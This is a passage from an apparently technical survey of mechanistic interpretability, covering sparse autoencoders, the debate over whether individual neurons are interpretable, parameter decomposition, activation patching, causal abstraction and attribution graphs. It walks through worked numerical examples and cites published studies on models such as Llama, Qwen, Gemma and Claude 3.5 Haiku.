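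The Matryoshka SAE now needs two latents to represent the activation instead of one. The loss produces these general latents, just as it produced the specific latent before. If the model really had a single feature for French legal text, this SAE would split it in two. Whether any SAE finds the units that the model uses is a separate question.

Other features may not fit a single latent in any design. For example, language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle. Engels reports a similar circle for the months, and evidence that both circles play a causal role. Suppose the seven days lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, centred on zero. An SAE could describe the circle with four latents, pointing right, left, up and down. If Monday is at the far right, it needs one latent with a value of 1, but Tuesday needs two, with values of 0.62 and 0.78. The L1 penalty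 is lower with a separate latent for each day, because the latent values then sum to only 1 for every day.

Each of those seven latents would be easy to name, but no single one would show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. That information is in the angles between their directions. Counting two days forward is a rotation of about 103° around the circle, and a researcher who studied the latents one at a time would probably miss this rotation. Engels used SAEs to find the circles, so researchers can still recover the structure from a dictionary by looking at groups of latents together.

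## Are the units an autoencoder finds the model's own?

Researchers make three different claims about the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The first is that a latent is readable, meaning that you can briefly describe when it is active. The second is that it is stable, meaning that a second autoencoder trained on the same model finds it too. The third and most ambitious is that the model computes with it, so that later layers respond to that particular quantity.

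A latent can be easy to interpret and stable across training runs without being one of the model's own units. For example, the single latent for French legal text has an obvious label, and the sparsity penalty could produce it every time even if the model's later layers only used "in French" and "about law" separately.

### Another seed, another dictionary

Stability is the easiest of these claims to test. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. They paired latents from different runs one to one by how closely their directions matched. For autoencoders with 131,072 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem in several layers of three language models. Autoencoders with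 ReLU and an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity.

The other 70% could still be real features of the model. If a model has ten equally useful features and an autoencoder has room for only three, two runs that each pick three at random will share 0.9 latents on average, which is also 30%. Every latent in both runs is real, but each dictionary misses seven of the ten features. Feature splitting can also lower the overlap. If one run has a latent for French text and the other has separate latents for French prose and French dialogue, a one-to-one match will leave one of the three unpaired.

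About 39,000 latents do recur, which is too many to be chance, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Something in the activations must favour these directions. But both runs use the same data and the same loss, so a preference built into the loss would also recur, as it does for French legal text. Paulo and Belrose treat the dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

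### Larger dictionaries and smaller parts

If autoencoders recovered a fixed list of features, a larger autoencoder should learn the same latents as a smaller one, plus new ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) by inserting latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and measuring the change in reconstruction error.

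A small dictionary with only the French latent, (1, 0), can rebuild the earlier activation (1.2, 1.6) as (1.2, 0), with a squared error of 1.6² = 2.56. Inserting a law latent, (0, 1), with a value of 1.6 reduces the error to zero, so this latent adds information the small dictionary lacked. If the small dictionary already has both latents, inserting the one for French legal text, (0.6, 0.8), with a value of 2 doubles the reconstruction to (2.4, 3.2) and raises the error from 0 to 4. This new latent repeats information the dictionary already has, and it can only help if it replaces the two older latents.

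Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the latents in larger dictionaries carried information missing from smaller ones. Others overlapped with latents in the smaller dictionaries and could replace them, so the larger dictionaries were partly representing the same information with different latents.

They also asked whether latents have parts. They trained a second, much smaller autoencoder to rebuild each of the first one's decoder directions from a few components. A latent for Einstein split into components for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. But the second autoencoder explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so it missed much of what distinguishes one latent from another.

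The incompleteness result seems to me solid evidence against any small dictionary, but it isn't evidence against the latents in a large one. The decomposition is harder to interpret. A model might well have a separate unit for Einstein whose direction is close to those for other scientists, because later layers should process them similarly in many ways. Testing this would require removing the part of the Einstein direction that the components leave out and checking whether the model can still distinguish Einstein from other famous German scientists. Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for the model's units another way or choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

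### Networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues checked saliency maps by randomising the classifier's weights, and the same idea works for readability scores. Researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. They had a language model describe the latents and score each description by how well it identified the texts on which the latent was active. The average scores were similar for trained and random networks, although a random network has learned nothing about language.

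One reason may be that a random network still preserves a lot of information about its input. Every "dog" starts with the same embedding, and random layers tend to keep similar vectors similar, so an autoencoder can find a latent that "the word dog" describes very well. More broadly, the researchers hypothesize that either the text already has the sparse structure an autoencoder is designed to extract and random layers preserve it, or random layers create such structure.

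The result is a serious problem for average scores but a much smaller one for individual latents. As a hypothetical example, suppose 80 of 100 latents in a trained model respond to single words and score 0.9, while the other 20 respond to more abstract features, such as errors in code, and score 0.7. The average is 0.86. A random network whose 100 latents all respond to single words and score 0.9 would have a higher average, despite having none of the abstract latents that make the trained model interesting. The researchers accept that some latents in trained models clearly reflect learned computation. They recommend including random networks as a routine baseline and measuring how abstract the latents are.

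So a high average score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. Anyone studying a particular latent should check whether an autoencoder trained on a random network would find a similar one.

### Latents that seemed to represent reasoning

A latent with an abstract label may be tracking the vocabulary that goes with the concept, not the concept itself. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (ICML 2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues tried to refute the labels of "reasoning features". Researchers usually find such latents by comparing activations on step-by-step reasoning with activations on other text, and keeping the latents that are much more active on the reasoning. But worked solutions are also full of phrases like "therefore" and "let me check".

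Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the tokens associated with each latent into text that contained no reasoning. This alone activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate latents in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For the remaining candidates, they had a language model write counterexamples, both texts without reasoning that activated the latent and paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but left the latent inactive. In a small steering experiment, changing the latents made little difference to the models' benchmark scores.

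This is good evidence against the labels. It is weaker evidence about what the latents do, because a latent that is active on "therefore" might still help the model continue an argument when the text contains one. The steering result counts against that, but it is small, and other components could compensate. The standard is also strict. Few labels would survive a determined search for a single exception, and a latent that tracks reasoning nine times out of ten would be good enough for some purposes. The study establishes that the usual selection method mostly finds something other than reasoning latents, but it does not rule out that a different method would find them.

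### The case for going back to neurons

All of these difficulties arise because an autoencoder is a second network that has to be set up and trained separately. Using neurons as the units avoids them, because a trained model has a fixed set of neurons, with no seed or dictionary size to choose and no reconstruction error to explain. Researchers gave up on neurons because they looked unreadable. When Bricken and colleagues rated how readable neurons in their one-layer model were in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. That view is still common. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that polysemanticity is widespread in language models.

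In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence. He had helped write the 2020 article that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, but he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail.

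Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing and, during training, comes to detect related things too. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" as well, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the "iy" and "do it yourself" responses would call the neuron polysemantic.

With enough ingenuity, one can find a common thread in almost any list of examples, so a unifying description is worth much more if it predicts new cases. The V shape does this reasonably well, since it separates the fox from the dobermann.

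His other evidence from image models depends less on interpretation. In the original InceptionV1, an image classifier from the 2010s, he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He reports that with architectural improvements, and no change to the model's size or training data, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons are easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He says the smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds of car. Under superposition, one would expect the smaller versions to pack unrelated things together instead.

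### The 90% figure

The claim about language models concerns "neuron poles". In many current models a neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u, and one output vector, w. For an activation x from the residual stream, it adds

SiLU(g · x) × (u · x) × w

to the residual stream, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is close to z for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones. If the first factor is 2 and the second is 3, the neuron adds 6w. If the second is −3, it adds −6w. The two signs can have quite different effects, so Cammarata counts them as separate poles.

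In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these numbers depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also activates weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him.

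Automated tools did at least part of the labelling, and they make mistakes in both directions. One tool reported unrelated functions for a neuron that responds to the Titanic. It analyzed only the preceding text and missed that the neuron often detected that "boat" came next.

The 90% figure therefore depends on how the contexts in which a neuron is active are grouped. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, reports interventions. It studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it can support the general idea but can't confirm the 90% figure.

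That model is a mixture of experts, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of the many MLPs in each layer. Tigges and colleagues kept only the most strongly active neurons in the chosen MLPs, set the remaining 92.2% to zero, and found that the model's loss at predicting text rose by 2.9%. So most of what these neurons contribute comes from a few strong activations.

They next traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes", or distinct computational roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

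Research agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each neuron. Given a description, another language model could distinguish a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" would do well even if the neuron had another, rarer role, because random text seldom mentions Colorado.

In a harder test, the language model had to predict the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers replaced the neuron's strong activations with the predicted ones and measured how much this reduced the extra loss caused by ablating the neuron. The predictions achieved 73% of the reduction that perfect predictions would have. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and perfect predictions could undo 0.08 of that, these would undo about 0.06. In a third test, the agents used the descriptions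 to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

### How other researchers responded

thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, collects reactions that range from talk of a historic moment, mostly from OpenAI staff who don't work on interpretability, to a more restrained "fine" from people who do. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as reported in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

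Much of the excitement came from comparing the 90% with a 2023 figure of 1.7%, from an OpenAI project to label neurons automatically that Cammarata worked on. thezvi objects that the two figures are not directly comparable. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and scored each description of a neuron by how well a language model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Having one main job is a different and probably easier standard to meet.

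Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, which makes for a fairer comparison, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The choice of model doesn't explain the rise from 1.7%, and neither does chance, since the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. But the standard still differs, so it's hard to say how much of the rise comes from better tools and how much from a more generous definition.

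Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, also has a financial interest in the answer, because its business depends on the inside of a model being intelligible. That is a reason to want other groups to replicate the results, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The first attempt at one looks at sparsity. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post by a pseudonymous group, applied the companion paper's test to 23 open models. The group fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Because the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. The other families without experts show the same trend, though much less steeply in some cases:

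| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This may not refute Cammarata. He expects larger models to have narrower neurons, and a model with narrower neurons would need more of them for the same text. The test is also somewhat stricter for larger models because their loss is lower. 2.9% of a loss of 3 is 0.087, while 2.9% of a loss of 2 is 0.058. But the result matters for anyone hoping to explain an output neuron by neuron. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 had a perfect label, they would have to follow about 286,000 neurons on a single token.

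inneratom-ai also found that the companion paper's sparsity figure depends on what one counts. Goodfire left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. Ranking its neurons together with the rest, the model has to keep 12% of its active neurons to stay within the same loss, compared with the reported 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. The group hasn't run that check on Goodfire's model, and its own test of the 90% claim is still to come.

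Another worry is about which texts the results cover. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) would like to see the method tried on jailbreaks, gibberish, and prompts with new patterns that the model has to learn as it reads, since unexpected behaviour is most likely on such inputs. The post suggests the standard that an explanation should tell us more than reading the prompt would. Hindustan Times reports a related worry from Nanda about completeness. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and neither label would reveal it.

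### Looking at what a neuron adds

The most useful independent support comes from Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they label neurons by what they contribute to the output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it contributes the name "John" to the output. An existing automated description of its activations doesn't mention that name.

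Shone and Dunlap tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. They report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model misstate a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

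This claim is narrower than Cammarata's and, I think, better supported. It allows a neuron to be active in unrelated contexts as long as its contribution makes sense in each. It also leaves open whether a single neuron is the right size of unit. If three neurons all add "John" and later layers respond only to the total, the model uses the total, and dividing it among the three tells us little.

Readable neurons needn't be the best tool for every job either. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods did.

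Neurons also cover only the MLPs, whereas many autoencoders work on the residual stream, where the architecture doesn't single out any coordinates. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that both sides may be partly right. She expects superposition in the residual stream, where there is more need for compression, but not in the MLP neurons, because using it everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, dictionaries of residual-stream directions could still be needed even if neurons are good units for the MLPs.

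### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. It writes a weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part projects the input onto one direction, v, and outputs the result along another direction, u. Training optimizes the parts so that, on any given input, all but a few can be removed without changing the output. Removing parts is an intervention on the model, so this method, unlike an ordinary autoencoder, includes a causal test in its definition of a unit.

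A simple example is a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged. One can split it into two parts that each copy one of the numbers, or into one part that handles their sum and another that handles their difference. Both splits add up to the same matrix, but on the input (1, 0) the first uses only one part and the second uses both. Training that rewards having few active parts will favor the first split if most inputs look like (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the second if most look like (1, 1) or (1, −1). The result still depends on the data and on a preference for few active parts, much as it does with autoencoders.

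Early versions of the method recovered known mechanisms from toy models, including the kind of small network that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition. Goodfire has since applied a version called VPD to a language model. Linsefors notes that fewer MLP parts remained in use than there were MLP neurons. She takes this as evidence against superposition in the MLPs, since one would expect more parts than neurons if the MLPs were computing many more features than they have neurons. The number could also be low because VPD merges separate mechanisms or misses some that are rarely needed. We can't tell which explanation is right from the count alone, or whether the parts line up with individual neurons.

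## How are causes traced through a model?

Naming a neuron or a latent does not show what the model does with it on a given prompt, so researchers test this with activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that lead to different outputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and see how the output changes.

### One pair of prompts

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted. They compare the runs using one number, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If this score is 5 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, the gap is 8.

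To test one attention head at the last token, the researcher

1. runs the clean prompt and saves the head's output,
2. runs the corrupted prompt, but replaces the head's output with the saved one and lets the later layers continue from there,
3. reads the new score.

If the score rises from −3 to 4.2, the patch has restored 7.2 of the 8 points, or 90%. The clean value at this head is enough to restore most of the difference in score, even though everything else comes from the prompt about Italy.

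The researcher can also go the other way and put the head's corrupted output into the clean run. One might expect the score to fall by 90% of the gap, but it need not:

| Role of the head | Clean value in the corrupted run | Corrupted value in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The only route to the answer | −3 rises to 5 (100%) | 5 falls to −3 (100%) |
| One of two heads that carry the same information | −3 rises to 4.2 (90%) | 5 falls to 4.2 (10%) |
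| One of two heads that the answer needs together | −3 rises to −2.2 (10%) | 5 falls to −2.2 (90%) |

A researcher who only restored clean values would miss the head in the last row, and one who only corrupted them would miss the head in the middle row. Che and Li therefore count a strong result in either direction as evidence that the model uses a component, but don't treat a weak result in one direction as evidence that it doesn't.

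Repeating the test at every layer and token produces a map of where the difference between the prompts matters. The map might show that the clean value matters at "France" in the early layers and at the last token in the later ones, and that attention moves it from one to the other. The map leaves out whatever the two prompts share. Both prompts contain the word "capital", so the components that recognise it have much the same values in both runs, and swapping them has little effect. To find those components, the researcher would need a different pair of prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is".

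### Testing a whole algorithm

Activation patching can locate information without showing what the model computes from it. To test a hypothesis about that computation, a researcher can write it as an algorithm, match each variable to part of the model's internal state, and check whether swapping that part with its value from another input changes the output exactly as the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set out the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), where they call the swap an interchange intervention.

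Suppose a model adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm first computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z. The researcher thinks that a certain activation holds S. On the input 1, 2, 3, the model outputs 6. The researcher runs it again on 1, 2, 3, but inserts the activation's value from the input 4, 5, 6, where S is 9. The algorithm predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. Other proposals predict different numbers:

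| What the activation holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 12 |
| y alone | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 |
| Nothing that the model uses | 6 |

Ordinary patching would score 9, 12 and 15 as different amounts of recovery, but only 12 matches the proposed algorithm's prediction. The researcher repeats the swap over many pairs of inputs and reports how often the model's output matches the prediction. If it matches for every variable and every combination of swaps, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts the model's output under intervention as well as on ordinary inputs.

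The researcher may have to search for the direction, or the space of several directions, that holds S. The more freedom the researcher has in this search, the weaker the evidence from a match. The researcher also has to think of the algorithm beforehand. That is easy for addition but hard for most of what a language model does, so other researchers have tried to build explanations from latents instead.

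### From latents to circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues looked for the latents of sparse autoencoders that make a model write "The nurse is" but "The nurses are". Patching tens of thousands of latents one by one would take too long, so they estimated each effect from the gradient:

effect ≈ (value on the other prompt − value on this prompt) × gradient of the score

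If a latent has a value of 2 after "The nurse" and 0 after "The nurses", and the score for "is" rises by 0.5 for each unit of the latent, switching to the plural value should lower the score by about 1. A single backward pass through the model gives this rate of change, the gradient, for every latent. The estimate can be poor when the score doesn't change linearly with the latent, so the researchers also used integrated gradients between the two values. They kept the latents with the largest estimated effects, then connected them by using the same method to estimate how each one affects those in later layers. Che and Li later re-tested 147 of the latents at values from ordinary inputs and found that the results depended on how they wrote those values into the model.

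The connections in such a circuit are hard to interpret because a non-linear MLP usually lies between two latents in different layers, so the effect of one latent on the other depends on everything else in the activation. A transcoder avoids this problem. It has the same two-layer structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its latents can replace the MLP.

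Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for the MLP in layer 5, for example, is

ŷ₅ = D₁a₁ + D₂a₂ + D₃a₃ + D₄a₄ + D₅a₅

where a₁ is the list of latent values in layer 1 and D₁ holds the directions those latents write into layer 5. This shortens the explanation when a model repeats a step over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path through seven Copenhagen latents in a row, and the cross-layer one reduced them to latents in layer 1.

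The shorter path is easier to read, but it may be wrong. In the separate transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced one another from layer to layer. The cross-layer version hides this, so it misdescribes the model if the model really works that way.

### How an attribution graph is built

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with transcoder latents, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. The two models still differ substantially, and small errors in early layers grow as later layers process them.

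To study one prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model with two further changes. It reuses the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run on that prompt, and it adds back the transcoder's error at each layer. These changes guarantee that its output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is correct.

With attention and normalisation fixed, the influence of one latent on another is a simple product:

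arrow from s to t = value of s × strength of the connection from s to t

The strength measures how closely the direction s writes to matches the direction t reads from, either directly or through attention. Suppose s has a value of 3 and writes along (0.6, 0.8), and t reads with weights (1, 0.5). The strength is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, and the arrow from s to t is 3 × 1 = 3. If the only other arrow into t is −0.5, the total is 2.5, and t is active if this exceeds its threshold.

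The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible output tokens and the corrections, which Ameisen and colleagues call error nodes. An error node has arrows going out but none coming in, so the graph doesn't show where its contribution comes from. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes while lowering the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%. The researchers then label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand.

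### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. Haiku completed one of the prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

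In the graph, latents for Dallas led to latents for Texas, which combined with latents for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also had direct arrows from Dallas to Austin.

An attribution graph explains the substitute, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the graph is only a hypothesis about Haiku until someone intervenes, because the latents belong to the transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues therefore changed the latents' contributions inside Haiku and observed the effect on its output. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents became less active, the latents for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the latents for naming a capital, Haiku gave completions that weren't capitals.

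They then replaced the Texas latents with the California latents from a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This result is expected if Haiku uses a two-step algorithm that first identifies the state and then finds its capital, but not if it has only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The swap is good evidence that Haiku can use a state represented in this way to find a capital. It is weaker evidence of how much the normal answer depends on the two-step route and how much on the shortcut, because some edits used values outside the ordinary range. The researchers suppressed latents by setting them to negative multiples of their usual values, and some swaps involving places other than US states needed stronger injections than the rest.

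### Does a model choose its rhyme in advance?

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found latents for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, which suggests that it did not pick "rabbit" only on reaching the end of the line.

Suppressing the "rabbit" latents at the line break changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". Injecting a latent for "green" from another poem made "green" the likely ending. In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. It usually rewrote the whole line to fit, as in "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Of the positions tested in the carrot poem, the edit worked only at the line break.

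The changes earlier in the line are the most informative, because a latent that only made "rabbit" more likely at the end would not explain why Haiku first wrote "like a starving". But such latents were found in only about half of the poems examined. The transcoder may have missed the others, or Haiku may not always choose the last word in advance.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to produce both that word and a context into which the word fits. They tested Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows, "accountant". Only the largest model chose "an" reliably.

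Hanna and Ameisen found latents for "accountant" that were active before the article ("a" or "an"). Setting these latents to zero made "an" less likely when the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely when the model had been wrong. Neither edit had much effect on prompts where "a" was correct, perhaps because the models prefer "a" anyway. The effect on "an" was much weaker when all the other latents were held fixed, so most of it passes through further steps rather than coming from the "accountant" latents pointing directly towards "an" in the unembedding.

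In rhyming couplets, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme ahead of time but seldom prepared the rest of the line for it.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the line-break experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. As in Haiku, editing latents for rhyming words had an effect at only one position. But in these models that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme, and never at the line break. Editing random latents also had the largest effect at the last token. The position with the largest effect may therefore partly reflect where an edit has the shortest route to the output rather than where the model selects the rhyme.

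Jacopin had no attribution graphs for these models and chose latents by the words they promote, which could miss a plan stored in another form. Another test avoided the transcoders by copying the entire residual stream at the line break, at every layer, from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. This is strong evidence that these models don't store the rhyme at the line break. They can attend to the earlier line when producing the rhyme. Because the models are far smaller than Haiku, the result limits how widely the original finding applies but doesn't contradict it.

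### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues judged that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only the successful cases and say that even these capture a small fraction of what happens in the model.

Many of the failures come from holding the attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which needs the same mechanism as the Dursley prompt. The graph shows an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the output but omits the interesting part, which is why the model attended to "Sally". When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that it says "B" because B is marked as correct, but not how the model determined that B was correct.

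An attention score depends on pairs of latents, one at each of two positions. A graph could in principle include these pairs, but Haiku's transcoder has on average 235 active latents per token, so a single score could involve up to about 55,000 pairs.

Error nodes hide other mechanisms. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write malware, with the request typed in a random mix of capital and small letters. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the mixed-case words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why it refused. A graph also shows only active latents, but sometimes the explanation is that one latent kept another inactive.

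They also checked how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first one in the original model. When they made the same edit in the local replacement model and the original, the changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially in later layers. In the case studies, they usually tried the edit over several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than testing a single range chosen in advance would. The graphs are useful for forming hypotheses about nearby steps, but they predict poorly how an edit will spread through the whole model.

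### Improvements in 2026

Outside groups can now build these graphs for open models. Anthropic released its tools, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have jointly published replications and extensions. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for cross-layer transcoders.

Labelling the nodes of an attribution graph is still slow. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to label and group them, and reports useful results on 15 reference graphs from one model. The method ignores each latent's layer and position and the arrows between latents, so it leaves out much of the information a person would use. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces back from a linear probe instead of an output token, which could show what the probe's output depends on, but it still treats attention as fixed.

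Other work changes how the transcoders learn. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds a term to the loss that helps the transcoders' outputs work with the rest of the model. Without this term, the reconstruction error stayed very low, but the predictions moved further from the original model's. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train the latents in each layer to predict those in the next, which produces clearer connections between layers. They rely mainly on ablation and steering as evidence that the latents matter, because the training directly rewards clearer connections.

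Some work on circuit tracing has also returned to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders and found that many latents closely match a single neuron in both what they read and what they write. In the late layers of Gemma 3, such latents account for over half of all activity. Latents that match no neuron vary more between training runs and agree less well with what the MLP computes.

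They then built a replacement model from the most active neurons and added a learned linear correction to each layer's output. Its predictions were closer to the original model's than those made with transcoders, but it reproduced the activations less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues, who did not use this correction, had found neurons worse than transcoders on both measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski also describe *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) as showing that, in some settings, circuits of neurons can be as small and faithful as circuits of learned latents.

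Transcoders do better than neurons in some cases. They had latents for about three quarters of 1,500 two-word phrases, almost none of which had its own neuron. The advantage of neurons is also weaker in early layers. But researchers can now easily check a node in a late layer by comparing it with the model's neurons. If it matches one, the model itself contains that unit.

### When a patch works for the wrong reason

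A patch along a direction can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024). Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for France and −1 for Italy, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but changing it would affect a later layer. The clean activation is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (−1, 0).

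A researcher now patches the direction that points equally along both coordinates, (0.71, 0.71). The projection onto this direction is 0.71 on the clean prompt and −0.71 on the corrupted one, so the direction appears to track the country. Replacing the corrupted projection with the clean one changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second coordinate, which is 0 on both prompts, is now 1, and the output changes. The patch has combined an unused copy of the information with a dormant pathway, but the result could be mistaken for evidence that the model stores the country along this direction.

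The projection stays within its natural range, so checking that range would not reveal the error. Patching each coordinate separately would reveal it, because neither patch has any effect. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that even intuitively correct explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the practical examples result largely from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Che and Li note that the construction relies on activations inside an MLP, where the output matrix maps some directions to zero, and that Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely in the residual stream.

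Later layers can also hide a component's importance by compensating when a researcher removes it. Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit of "Paris" and a late MLP subtracts 3. When a researcher ablates the head, the MLP subtracts only 0.5, so the logit falls by 1.5 instead of 4. This differs from two heads carrying the same information, because the later layer changes its output in response to the ablation.

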